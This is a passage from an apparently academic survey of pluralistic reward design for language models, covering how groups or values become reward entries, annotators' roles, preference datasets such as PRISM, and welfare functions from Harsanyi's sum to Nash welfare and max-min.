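Even when the list covers everyone, how finely it divides them can change which policy wins, without any change in their preferences. Suppose the developer splits group C into two entries, perhaps by age, and both halves have the same rewards as C had. Before the split, the plain sum was 1.8 for P, 1.7 for Q and 1.5 for R, so P came first. After the split, the sums are 1.9, 2.1 and 2.0, so Q wins. Splitting C into four such entries gives 2.1, 2.9 and 3.0, so R wins.

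Conitzer and colleagues discuss a related problem in online voting, where a person might gain by voting under several accounts. A voting rule that removes this incentive is called false-name-proof. The plain sum over groups is not false-name-proof, because a group can double its influence by persuading the developer that it is two groups.

For groups of people, a simple remedy is to weight each entry by the number of people in it. C's two halves then count for 5% each, so dividing the group doesn't change the total. But developers do not always want population weights. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, combined simulated opinions from demographic groups to predict how whole populations answer surveys, and equal weights worked best overall. A developer who adopts equal weights for that reason also makes the result depend on how people are divided into groups.

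Copying an entry doesn't change what max-min chooses, because the lowest number stays the same, but splitting a group whose members differ can. If C's 0.5 under R were an average of 0.2 for one half and 0.8 for the other, while both halves got 0.4 under Q, splitting C would move max-min from R to Q. That seems better, because C's average hid how badly half the group did under R. But every group's average hides someone, and the developer has to stop dividing at some point.

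When the entries stand for values, there is no headcount to base the weights on. A list with separate entries for toxicity, bias and ethics may count much the same concern three times and factuality only once. Somebody has to judge how much overlap is acceptable and adjust the weights.

### Can the entries come from data?

Researchers have tried finding the entries by analysing people's choices, or having an AI model score a list of principles. Both methods change who decides what each entry stands for, but the decision still has to be made.

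| Source of the entries | Who ends up deciding | How many entries |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic labels | Whoever wrote the survey's categories, and the developer who selects from them | As many as have enough respondents |
| Clusters of people who choose alike | The people in the data, and the designer who limits the number of clusters | As many as have enough comparisons to fit a reward |
| Preference directions from anonymous feedback | The designers, who fix the number of directions and the behaviours to compare | Tests with 2 to 5 objectives |
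| Named principles judged by an AI model | Whoever picks the principles, and the AI model that interprets them | About 12 in one test |
| Learned value systems | Whoever names the values, while people's choices set the weights | Tests with 2 and 3 values, giving about 4 to 6 clusters |

The number of objectives matters most when the developer wants policies ready for every plausible weighting. If weights vary in steps of 0.1, there are 11 ways to divide the weight between two objectives, 286 for four, and 92,378 for ten. Vamplew and colleagues give the ten basic human values in a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz as an example of a list of objectives that most current methods would struggle with.

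**Clusters.** A clustering method groups people who tend to make the same choices, so the groups follow actual disagreement. That disagreement may not be about values, though. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), which clusters annotators by how much they agree, also lists unclear guidelines, missing context and ambiguous text as causes of disagreement. A cluster could therefore consist of people who misread the instructions.

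Limiting the number of clusters can also hide a small group's preferences. If a method that allows only two clusters puts B and C together, their combined average reward is 0.625 under P, 0.55 under Q and 0.5 under R. P is then best for both clusters, and the vector no longer shows the conflict with C, just as when the developer left C out.

To find clusters, the developer needs to know which choices came from the same person. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that for any single question, anonymous forced choices can't separate lasting disagreement from random choice. A 50–50 split might also mean that everyone wanted to say "neither", which would show if people could abstain. Asking the same people twice measures lasting disagreement, because

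(chance that two people disagree) − (chance that one person disagrees with themselves) = τ/2,

where τ is the variance between people in their average choice, with the two options scored as +1 and −1.

In the earlier example with a mild majority of 70% and a strong minority of 30%, two randomly chosen people disagree about 50% of the time, while one person asked twice gives different answers about 29% of the time. If everyone had the same 51.7% chance of picking a, both figures would be about 50%. The formula assumes that a person's second answer is independent of their first, given their preferences. If people remembered and repeated their first answers, the disagreement would look more stable than it is.

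**Preference directions.** In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) try to do without annotators' identities by pooling many questions. Their method turns each recorded behaviour into a list of numerical features and, for every comparison, subtracts the rejected behaviour's features from the preferred one's. Principal component analysis then finds the directions along which these differences vary most. A new user answers some comparisons, and the method weights each direction by how well it predicts the answers. The weighted total is that user's reward.

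These directions may not represent much of the disagreement between people. Reversing someone's choice only changes the sign of a difference, and the analysis treats a difference and its opposite alike except when it subtracts the overall average. The directions therefore depend mainly on how the recorded behaviours differ. If the recorded behaviours don't vary in some respect that people care about, no direction will represent it.

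Kalra and colleagues tested the method on simulated control tasks, including a robot arm in a kitchen, with simulated users who each cared about a single objective. With anonymous feedback, the method predicted 90% of a user's choices when the kitchen had two possible tasks, 83% with three and 72% with four, compared with 50% for guessing. The trained policies completed the user's preferred task in only 33%, 24% and 5% of attempts. When the method could use annotators' identities, these success rates rose to 83%, 80% and 66%. Identities therefore seem to matter a great deal here, even though the method can run without them. The method also serves one user at a time, so it offers candidate entries for the vector but no way to combine different people's preferences.

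**Named principles.** *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) describes a method called MORLAIF, in which each entry stands for a written principle, such as factuality, empathy or conciseness. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo compares pairs of answers on one principle at a time. Williams trains a separate preference model on the judgments for each principle, and a scalarisation combines the models' scores into a reward for the language model. The paper gives the number of principles as 12 but lists 13 names. Williams chose them, drawing on Anthropic's constitution for training its models and on an earlier set.

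Separate entries can expose a problem that a single score would hide. When Williams fitted weights to a dataset of human preferences, only the entry for avoiding sycophancy got a negative weight, because people had preferred the more sycophantic answers. A developer can set that weight to zero, or make it positive to discourage flattery, without collecting new feedback. This overrules the people in the dataset, probably for good reason, but the developer should have to disclose it.

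Human judges preferred a 7-billion-parameter model trained with MORLAIF by a large margin over one trained on a single AI-judged reward. The advantage measured by GPT-4-Turbo shrank as models got larger, so it may be small for today's much bigger models. The choice of scalarisation made no detectable difference, even between a weighted sum and max-min. Good answers often score well on relevance, helpfulness and understandability together, which may be why the scalarisation rules rarely gave different results. The result could be very different if the entries stood for groups of people with opposed preferences.

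Entries that stand for principles can also reflect people's preferences. Conitzer and colleagues suggest treating principles as voters that rank the answers, and note that people could choose the principles in an earlier vote. People could then vote to include an entry for factuality, but the AI model would still determine what counts as factual.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) combines values named by the designer with learned clusters of participants. Each participant compares pairs of behaviours once for each value and once for overall preference. The method learns a reward vector that everyone shares from the comparisons on each value, and a set of weights for each cluster from the overall preferences. It alternates between assigning participants to the cluster that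 best predicts their choices and updating the rewards and weights. It then trains a policy for each cluster.

The number of clusters depends on how the designers weigh predicting each participant's choices against keeping the clusters distinct. In a firefighting simulation with two values, professionalism and saving lives at all costs, 15 simulated agents held five different sets of weights. The method usually found four clusters, which predicted about 97% of the agents' preferences. In a driving simulation with achievement, safety and comfort as the values, 28 agents held 14 sets of weights. The method found four to six clusters, which predicted about 91% of preferences. Most of the sets had to share a cluster, so some agents got a policy trained for weights other than their own.

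Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume near-consensus on what each value means, and give medicine as a field where this holds. Their experiments can't test the assumption, because the simulated agents all judged safety and comfort by the same underlying rewards. With people, the comparisons on each value would at least show where the consensus fails, but they would require many judgments. With three values, each person would make four judgments for every pair of behaviours, one for each value and one overall, and each simulated agent supplied 200 of each kind.

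## Who supplies the feedback, and in what capacity do they speak?

Once a developer has chosen what the entries stand for, people have to judge answers, and the developer needs a reason to act on their judgments. If an annotator labels an answer about immigration as offensive and the developer disagrees, whether the developer may overrule the label depends on the annotator's job. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three possible jobs, called extension, evidence and authority.

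### Extension, evidence and authority

Under extension, annotators apply the developer's views to more cases than the developer has time to judge, so a label the developer disagrees with counts as a mistake. The InstructGPT team wrote, "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The team wrote the labelling instructions, answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and tended to reject applicants who agreed with its labels less than 75% of the time.

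Annotators who give evidence know something the developer doesn't, such as whether a drug dose is correct or whether their community finds a word offensive. Ignoring them would be unreasonable for a developer with no better source. Coyne places Anthropic's early RLHF research in this category because the researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not select them for agreement.

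Annotators with authority represent the wider population, so their choice counts even if it is wrong, much as a legislature's vote counts for citizens who think it mistaken.

Each job calls for a different way of collecting data:

| Job | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check the labels | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Against the developer's own labels, or other annotators' | As noise, so a majority label is usually enough |
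| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Against other annotators' labels | As error, so a majority label is defensible |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither check fits, since views may really differ | As part of the answer, so keep the proportions |
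| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither check fits | As a conflict to settle fairly, perhaps by majority rule |

The last column matters a lot for a vector reward. If five annotators each have an independent 70% chance of recognising a true statement, their majority is right 84% of the time, so keeping only the majority label improves the data. But if 70% of a community finds a joke acceptable and 30% finds it offensive, keeping only the majority label removes the disagreement that the developer wanted to measure.

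In practice, developers often mix these jobs. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and could reasonably have wondered whose idea of harm to use. Coyne suspects that such instructions produce a mix of guesses about company policy, reports of community standards and personal opinions, which may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. It is worse when a developer presents annotators as speaking for the public but removes those who disagree with its staff, because the developer then appears to share responsibility for what the model does while keeping control of it.

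Coyne recommends collecting feedback on each quality separately and choosing the annotators' role to suit each one. He would leave tone mostly to the developer, ask knowledgeable people about drug doses, ask the community about offensiveness, and give representatives authority over whether a model takes sides in political controversies. This fits a vector reward with one entry per value, because each entry can come from different people. Collecting feedback separately costs more, and it leaves open how much weight each entry should get. Coyne replies that this question, too, could be left to the developer, put to people with relevant knowledge, or decided by representatives.

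### What would give annotators authority?

Coyne thinks a single annotator has no authority over anyone, but a group could gain it only if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by its choices. He bases the sampling condition on the work of philosophers who would choose legislators by lot. Developers rarely state their agreement, but he thinks it can show in how they define the annotators' role and word their instructions.

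One objection is that annotators answer to the developer, who hires them, writes their questions and decides how to combine their answers. Coyne replies that an organisation can create roles that have authority over it. Governments, for example, set up independent agencies to supervise the government itself, and a developer could similarly design the process and then not interfere with it.

The reply shows that annotators could have authority, but not that any currently do. An agency is independent only to the extent that the government would find it hard to overrule. Similarly, if a developer can quietly discard labels it dislikes, the annotators are only giving advice, so the developer's agreement seems too weak to count if it appears only in the wording of the instructions. That agreement also binds only the developer. Users and other affected people haven't agreed to anything, which becomes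 a bigger problem when the decision is which welfare function to use.

### How representative are the best datasets?

To check the sampling condition, we need to know who the annotators were, and many preference datasets don't include this information. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They gave their demographic details, described their values, wrote instructions for how an AI should behave, and rated how much qualities such as factuality and creativity mattered to them. Each person then had about six conversations with language models. They were asked to have two about their values and two about a controversial subject. They rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The dataset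 has 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

PRISM's British and American participants include samples matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. But the full pool contains only English speakers and is disproportionately White, Western and educated. Because participants wrote their own prompts, two people seldom judged the same answers.

PRISM shows how much the choice of annotators can matter. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew small groups from the American sample, let each group pick its favourite model, and calculated how well that model suited other people. Groups of 100 men tended to pick models that suited the whole sample less well than those picked by representative groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white people seemed to pick models that suited the whole sample better than the representative groups' choices did, but suited people who were not white less well. A developer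 who looked only at the average would have preferred the all-white panel. Even the most popular model was a participant's favourite only 45% of the time when shown alongside three others.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* introduces a larger dataset, Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons made by 3,603 annotators from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see directly where people disagreed about the same answers. Annotators explained 44% of their choices in writing. The instructions asked only for personal opinion: "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value." The labels therefore can't be treated as an extension of the developer's judgment, but they can serve as evidence of people's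 views or, if a developer agreed to be bound by them, as something like votes.

The researchers report that it was hard to recruit a representative group of annotators. All annotators needed some English to read the instructions. People over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. In India, 69% of the annotators were men. The researchers put together a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it on education as well. They also kept politics, health and human rights out of the prompts they wrote, so disagreement on those subjects appears only where annotators raised them.

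Even a perfectly representative group of people can choose only among the answers they are shown. The same researchers surveyed 15,000 people and compared their preferences with the answers of 21 language models. The models' answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, while many people preferred answers that reflected tradition or security. When a model generated four answers independently, on average only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. Asking a model to generate four answers together that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

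To test whether this affected training, the researchers had an AI judge relabel PRISM's prompts as if the annotator always preferred one kind of value. Fine-tuning on PRISM's original answers barely moved models towards that value. With the more diverse answers, the fine-tuned models beat the original models in roughly 70–90% of comparisons. A group can therefore have its own entry and plenty of honest annotators, but the reward can still fail to reflect what the group wants if none of the answers they compared expressed it.

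PRISM and Community Alignment partly meet the first condition for authority, but neither dataset requires developers to follow the results.

### Whose opinions do reward models favour?

Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models: Beaver, LLM-Blender, Starling, UltraRM, and three from the OpenAssistant project, built on DeBERTa, Pythia-1B and Pythia-7B. The main test used OpinionQA, a set of 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. For each question, Yang had the model score every possible answer, then converted the scores into probabilities with the exponential formula that underlies the Bradley–Terry model. Yang rated the model's alignment with a group on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher scores when these probabilities were closer to how the group had answered.

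The level of alignment depended mostly on the model. On PRISM, alignment with all participants together ranged from 0.73 for Beaver to 0.93 for Pythia-7B. But the models favoured groups in a fairly similar order. On OpinionQA, the rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.30 for ethnicity and 0.05 for citizenship. The models agreed most with people from the American South who had less formal education.

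Some of this could come from the measure itself. It turns small gaps between scores into nearly equal probabilities, so a model that hardly distinguishes between answers will look close to any group whose members are evenly split, even if its scores match nobody's opinions. Several such models would also look close to the same groups. The finding is still worrying, because a developer who swaps one reward model for another may keep much the same bias, but it doesn't establish that the models' scores reflect those groups' views.

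Prompting did not fix the problem. Yang tried three ways of telling reward models to answer as a member of a given group, but the effects were small, and most models matched the groups better without the instruction.

Yang collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, have since tested 27 reward models, including some that topped the standard benchmark at release. They measured stereotypes, safety and moral judgment, so their study doesn't show whether newer models still favour the same groups' opinions. But it gives a reason to doubt that better models alone will solve the problem. Among 24 models with published benchmark scores, higher scores went with less racial and religious stereotyping (correlations of 0.56 and 0.52 with avoiding stereotypes), but not with less gender stereotyping (−0.37).

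They also found that one model's accuracy on everyday moral judgments rose from 39% to 99.6% when the prompt spelled out the task. Yang's main experiments used a single question format, so other formats might give a different order of groups.

### Can a language model stand in for the missing people?

Developers can save money by having a language model predict what each person would choose. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, compared such predictions with people's own choices. They invited PRISM's participants back after two years, and 530 people talked with four models and ranked them. GPT-4o then ranked the models in each person's place, using that person's background, values and stated preferences.

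The stand-ins predicted average preferences well but were much worse at predicting individual ones. Estimates of the four models' overall popularity based on simulated rankings had a correlation of at least 0.98 with estimates based on real rankings. GPT-4o picked a participant's favourite model 40% of the time when it read that person's own conversations and 32% of the time when it held the conversations itself, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants were not perfectly consistent either, but the model they ranked first was also the one they rated highest 69% of the time.

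Two of the four models had learned from PRISM's data, one from everyone's pooled preferences and the other with an adjustment for each individual. Participants rated the individually adjusted model about 1.5 points out of 100 higher, but the stand-ins that read the real conversations mistakenly rated the pooled model higher.

Errors in predicting individuals' preferences may do little harm to a pooled reward if they cancel out. But a vector reward depends on how people differ, which GPT-4o predicted badly when it stood in for them. Newer models may well do better, but a developer would need feedback from real people to find out.

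### Spending a limited budget

Suppose the developer in the three-policy example can collect 1,000 judgments of one pair of answers. Sampling users in proportion gives 600 judgments from group A, 300 from B and 100 from C. If opinion within each group is about evenly divided, the standard error of the measured share is 2.0 percentage points for A, 2.9 for B and 5.0 for C. Proportional sampling, which seems neutral, therefore gives the least precise estimate for the smallest group. Dividing the judgments equally among the groups would make the standard error 2.7 points for each.

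Extra labels from C would also give C more influence over a pooled reward. With separate rewards, however, the developer can oversample C to measure its preferences accurately and decide later how much weight to give them.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, turn the allocation into an explicit optimisation problem. Their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition, starts with AI-predicted labels for everyone and chooses which ones to replace with human labels. Let S be the set of comparisons that go to humans. Person i's accuracy score is

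Uᵢ(S) = 1 − (1/M) · Σⱼ E[(p̂ᵢⱼ − Yᵢⱼ)²],

where M is the number of comparisons per person and the sum covers those that S leaves to the AI. Yᵢⱼ is 1 if the person prefers the first answer and 0 otherwise, and p̂ᵢⱼ is the AI's predicted probability that they do. A prediction of 90% costs 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Human labels cost nothing, because the method treats them as correct. It then looks for the affordable set S that maximises

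J(S) = Σᵢ wᵢ · (Uᵢ(S) + ε)^ρ / ρ, with ρ ≤ 1.

The weight wᵢ is the priority the developer gives person i, and ε is a small positive constant. At ρ = 1, equal improvements count equally for everyone, apart from the weights. Lower values of ρ favour people whom the current labels represent badly. At ρ = 0, a logarithm replaces the power.

The value of a person's label is very nearly the expected improvement in that person's score multiplied by wᵢ(Uᵢ + ε)^(ρ−1), where wᵢ is the person's weight and Uᵢ is their score. In one of their main settings, Ding and colleagues use ρ = −5 and ε = 0.5 and double the weight of a target group. If someone outside the group has a score of 0.75 and a member has a score of 0.90, the outsider's lower score makes the same improvement count 1.97 times as much, which almost exactly offsets the member's double weight.

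Before paying for a label, the method uses three other language models to estimate how wrong the AI prediction is. If all the models share a misconception about a group, their predictions will agree, the estimated error will be small, and the method will buy few labels from that group, whose members may be the people who most need them.

In the main test, the method collected true labels for 20% of the comparisons and used AI predictions for the rest. The test measured how accurately, on average, each policy predicted people's preferences. A policy trained on this mixture closed 75–86% of the gap between a policy trained only on AI labels and one trained only on true labels. A competing method that ignored whose labels it collected closed 50–59%.

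However, this test used invented people with synthetic preferences, and the "human" labels were answers already stored in the dataset. *PRISM-X* suggests that AI predictions about real people would start out less accurate. Human labels would then have more errors to correct, but the method would probably also be worse at finding them.

The priorities had a large effect on the data. With ρ = 1, doubling the weight of a target group containing a tenth of the people allocated more than a third of the labels to that group. Its accuracy score rose by 9 to 10 percentage points, while the average score and the score of the worst-represented tenth fell. Lowering ρ to −5 partly reversed those losses but reduced the target group's score somewhat.

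The priorities had very little effect on the trained policies. In the two collections of simulated people where Ding and colleagues varied the settings, average accuracy, accuracy for the target group, and accuracy for the worst-served tenth each changed by at most 0.13 points. One possible reason is that a single policy learns from everyone's labels, so a label from one person also improves predictions about people with similar preferences.

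## How do weights and welfare functions turn the vector into one decision?

After collecting feedback, the developer has a vector for each policy and needs a rule for choosing between vectors. The usual rule is a weighted sum, Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is group i's average reward and wᵢ is its weight. With equal weights, it picks P in the three-policy example. As before, we assume that a reward of 0.5 means the same thing for every group.

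### What a weight can stand for

A developer might weight each group by its population, so that every user counts equally. The weights are then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and P scores 0.79, Q 0.64 and R 0.50. P's lead grows because the two groups that prefer it contain 90% of users.

Weights can also reflect stakes, or how much a group stands to gain or lose. If members of group C rely on the model for advice about disability benefits, and everyone else mostly uses it for entertainment, there is a case for counting each member of C several times. In the example, each of them would have to count more than six times as much as a member of A or B for Q to rank above P, and more than fifteen times as much for R to rank above Q.

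Stake weights are easy to get wrong, because the rewards may already include the stakes. If C's rewards range widely because the advice matters a lot to them, a stake weight counts the stakes twice. But if the developer has rescaled every group's rewards to run from 0 to 1, that has removed the stakes, and weights can restore them.

A third possibility is to weight by need. A fixed weight can represent need that comes from circumstances outside the model, such as poverty or illness. But need can also mean doing badly under the policy. Group C is in need under P, where it gets 0.1, but not under R, where everybody gets 0.5. No fixed weight can represent this kind of need, so a developer who cares about it has to use a non-linear rule.

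### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

The best-known argument for weighted sums is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It relies on von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, which measures how much someone values an outcome by the gambles they would accept. The scale can run from 0 for a person's worst outcome to 1 for their best. If they are indifferent between getting some other outcome for certain and taking a gamble with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, that outcome has a utility of 0.7.

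Such a scale exists if the person's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory. The most important axiom, independence, requires that a person who prefers gamble *a* to gamble *b* also prefers a 50% chance of *a* to a 50% chance of *b* when the other 50% gives the same outcome in both cases.

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives the theorem these premises:

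- For each person, the ranking of gambles by how good they are for that person obeys the axioms.
- The overall ranking of gambles, from a moral point of view, obeys them too.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

The conclusion is that the overall ranking must follow a weighted sum of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

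To see why, let W be the overall value of a gamble. The last premise implies that gambles which are equally good for everybody are equally good overall, so W can depend only on the vector of people's expected utilities. Suppose a coin toss decides between two outcomes with utility vectors **u** and **v**. Each person's expected utility is halfway between their utilities in the two outcomes, so the coin toss has the vector (**u** + **v**)/2. The overall ranking also obeys expected utility theory, so the value of the coin toss is halfway between W(**u**) and W(**v**). The same holds for any other odds, and only weighted sums plus a constant have this property.

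The sum passes this test in the three-policy example. A coin toss between P and R gives the groups (0.7, 0.65, 0.3) on average, which adds up to 1.65, halfway between P's total of 1.8 and R's total of 1.5. The geometric mean fails the test because its value for the coin toss is 0.515, while the halfway point between its values for P and R is 0.458.

The theorem does not fix the weights. d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, point out that they could be negative if the last premise covered only cases where everybody is indifferent. The stronger premise makes them positive. To make them equal, d'Aspremont and Mongin add an anonymity axiom, which says that it makes no difference who gets which utility. This axiom treats a utility of 0.7 for A as the same amount as 0.7 for C, which people's choices between gambles don't establish. Multiplying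 C's utilities by ten and dividing C's weight by ten leaves the overall ranking unchanged. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted version of utilitarianism. In the three-policy example, requiring positive weights rules out none of the policies, since each of P, Q and R wins under some set of positive weights.

### Is it welfare that gets added up?

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection, which would hold even if everyone agreed on the weights. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities describe preferences between gambles, and Harsanyi gave no reason to think they also measure how well someone's life is going.

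Suppose two people have utilities of 0.9 and 0.1 under one policy and 0.5 each under another, so the sums are equal. If each person's well-being is the square of their utility, as it might be if they are cautious about gambling with their well-being, total well-being is 0.82 under the first policy and 0.50 under the second. Squaring doesn't change how either person ranks outcomes, so we can't tell from those rankings which scale measures well-being. Sen concluded that Harsanyi had proved something about the form of the overall ranking and much less about utilitarianism.

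Harsanyi thought that using one set of numbers to choose policies while refusing to call them welfare was an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves defends him better by arguing that, before decision theory, words like "well-being" probably didn't pick out one precise scale, so there was no definite quantity for Harsanyi to have missed. On this view, he proposed a way to make the word precise and showed what followed, and the dispute is about what the word means.

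Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) reply formally in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. They start with an observer who already ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being, and assume that this ranking can be extended to gambles without breaking Harsanyi's premises. They prove that the observer's measures of well-being must be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Anyone else who accepts the premises must therefore rank outcomes by a weighted sum of well-being, though the weights may be unequal.

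A critic could reject the assumption about gambles. If people are more cautious than their expected well-being warrants, maximising total expected well-being sometimes means choosing a gamble that everyone would rather avoid, which violates Harsanyi's last premise. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, considers another reply, from Broome and Risse. He grants that it identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he doesn't think it vindicates Harsanyi.

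Wojtowicz and colleagues cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify considering only weighted sums, but the theorem concerns a utility scale inferred from choices between gambles. They derive utilities from people's choices between pairs of options, using the Bradley–Terry formula, which estimates the size of a preference from how consistently someone chooses. The two scales might agree, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it, and developers rarely ask annotators to choose between gambles.

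### Rules that favour the worse off

Many people reject the sum because it ignores how rewards are distributed. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) points out that equal weights favour giving two users 10 and 0 over giving them 4 each. A utilitarian can reply that, if the numbers are right, the first user's gain of 6 is larger than the second user's loss of 4. But the numbers may be wrong, and many people would reject the trade even if they trusted them.

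Fan and colleagues list some requirements for a fair welfare function:

- Monotonicity: raising somebody's reward without lowering anyone else's increases welfare.
- Symmetry: swapping rewards between people leaves welfare unchanged.
- The Pigou–Dalton principle: moving some reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one, by less than the gap between them, increases welfare.

The plain sum meets the first two requirements and fails the third, because a transfer doesn't change the total.

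One family of functions runs all the way from the average to max-min. For positive rewards, the p-mean is

W_p(**v**) = ((v₁ᵖ + … + v_nᵖ)/n)^(1/p).

At p = 1, the p-mean is the average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, also called Nash welfare, and as p falls to minus infinity, it becomes the minimum. Kim and colleagues note that the p-means are the only welfare functions that satisfy a set of standard axioms, including monotonicity, symmetry and independence of scale. Independence of scale here means that multiplying everybody's rewards by the same number doesn't change the ranking. For every finite p below 1, the p-mean also satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle.

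| p | P | Q | R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 0.600 | 0.567 | 0.500 | P |
| 0.8 | 0.570 | 0.564 | 0.500 | P |
| 0.7 | 0.554 | 0.562 | 0.500 | Q |
| 0 (Nash) | 0.416 | 0.552 | 0.500 | Q |
| −3 | 0.144 | 0.506 | 0.500 | Q |
| −4 | 0.132 | 0.493 | 0.500 | R |
| Minus infinity (max-min) | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.500 | R |

A small move away from the average rules out P, and Q then ranks first until p falls below −3. Someone unsure whether p should be 0.5 or −2 would therefore choose Q either way.

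The p-means work like weights based on need, because the value of a small gain to a group is proportional to the group's current reward raised to the power p − 1. Under policy P, group A has a reward of 0.9 and group C has 0.1, so at p = 0 a small gain for C counts nine times as much as the same gain for A. At p = −1 it counts 81 times as much. C's extra weight shrinks as its reward rises.

These figures weight every group equally. A developer can instead weight the terms by population, replacing 1/n with each group's share of users. Nash welfare then gives 0.70 for P, 0.63 for Q and 0.50 for R, so P wins again, and Q overtakes it only when p falls to somewhere between −0.3 and −0.4. If a developer reports that a model maximises Nash welfare but doesn't report the weights, readers therefore learn little about how the model treats small groups. This doesn't apply to max-min, which ignores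 weights.

### Nash welfare and the problem of zero

Written out, Nash welfare is

N(**v**) = (v₁ × v₂ × … × v_n)^(1/n).

Nash welfare multiplies the groups' rewards together, so doubling one group's reward exactly makes up for halving another's. Fan and colleagues use it as their main example of a fair rule that still values efficiency. They also like that multiplying all of one group's rewards by a constant never changes which policy ranks highest, so the developer doesn't have to put the groups' rewards on the same scale.

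This insensitivity to scale has a moral drawback. Nash welfare would make the same choice even if C's rewards were ten times as large because its members cared ten times as much. The usual defence is that a developer often can't tell whether large numbers reflect strong feelings or an arbitrary scale, and that ignoring the scale is then the safer mistake. That seems right for rewards learned from ordinary comparisons, but it is less convincing if the developer has good evidence about what is at stake for each group.

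Nash welfare depends on where zero is. If we add 2 to every reward in the example, the products become 17.1 for P, 16.8 for Q and 15.6 for R, so P beats Q. Bradley–Terry fitting leaves the zero point arbitrary, so an apparently harmless change to the reward models could reverse the decision.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, use a family of rules that avoids this problem:

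A_α(**v**) = (1/α) · log((e^(αv₁) + … + e^(αv_n))/n).

The rule is the average at α = 0 and approaches max-min as α falls to minus infinity. Adding the same constant to every reward adds that constant to the result, so the ranking stays the same. But multiplying every reward by a constant can change the ranking, which it can't do with p-means. In the three-policy example, the choice moves from P to Q between α = −0.5 and −0.6, and from Q to R between −8 and −9. The p-means move through the policies in the same order, so in this example the choice of family matters less than how far the developer goes towards max-min.

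Park and colleagues also mention a version of Nash welfare from bargaining theory, which subtracts each group's minimum reward before multiplying. Adding a constant to a group's rewards then has no effect, because the minimum changes by the same amount. If the minimum is taken over P, Q and R, only Q has a positive product, since P gives C its minimum and R gives A and B theirs. However, adding a terrible policy to the candidates lowers the minimum, and so can change which of the others wins.

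### Max-min

Max-min ranks options only by their smallest entry, so it selects R. It fails strict monotonicity because it ranks (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.9, 0.5) equally. The usual fix, leximin, breaks ties by comparing the next-lowest entries, and so on up the list.

Even with this repair, R would beat a policy with rewards of (0.99, 0.99, 0.49). Groups A and B would give up nearly half their reward so that C could gain 0.01. Most people find this excessive, and it looks even worse with population weights, because C is only a tenth of the users.

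The philosopher John Rawls defended a maximin rule by asking what people would choose if they didn't know which position in society they would occupy. Harsanyi had used much the same thought experiment to reach the opposite conclusion. Someone with an equal chance of being any user can expect 0.79 under P and 0.50 under R, so under ordinary decision theory they should choose P. Rawls denied that people should rely on such odds when so much is at stake and they can't choose again.

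How persuasive this is depends on what a reward of 0.1 stands for. Accepting a one-in-ten chance of dull answers seems reasonable, but Rawls's caution is much easier to agree with if 0.1 means dangerous medical advice.

### The generalised Gini function

*Generalized gini inequality indices* (Weymark, 1981) introduced the function that Vamplew and colleagues use in their two-layer design. The function, G, is a weighted sum that gives lower rewards larger weights, so it favours the worse off but still counts everyone else.

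With weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 from the worst-off group upwards, P scores 0.467, Q 0.517 and R 0.500, so Q wins. The function becomes the average when the weights are equal, and max-min when all the weight is on the lowest entry. If the weights are positive and strictly decreasing, the function meets all three of Fan and colleagues' requirements. Unlike Nash welfare, it ranks policies the same way after the developer adds a constant to every reward.

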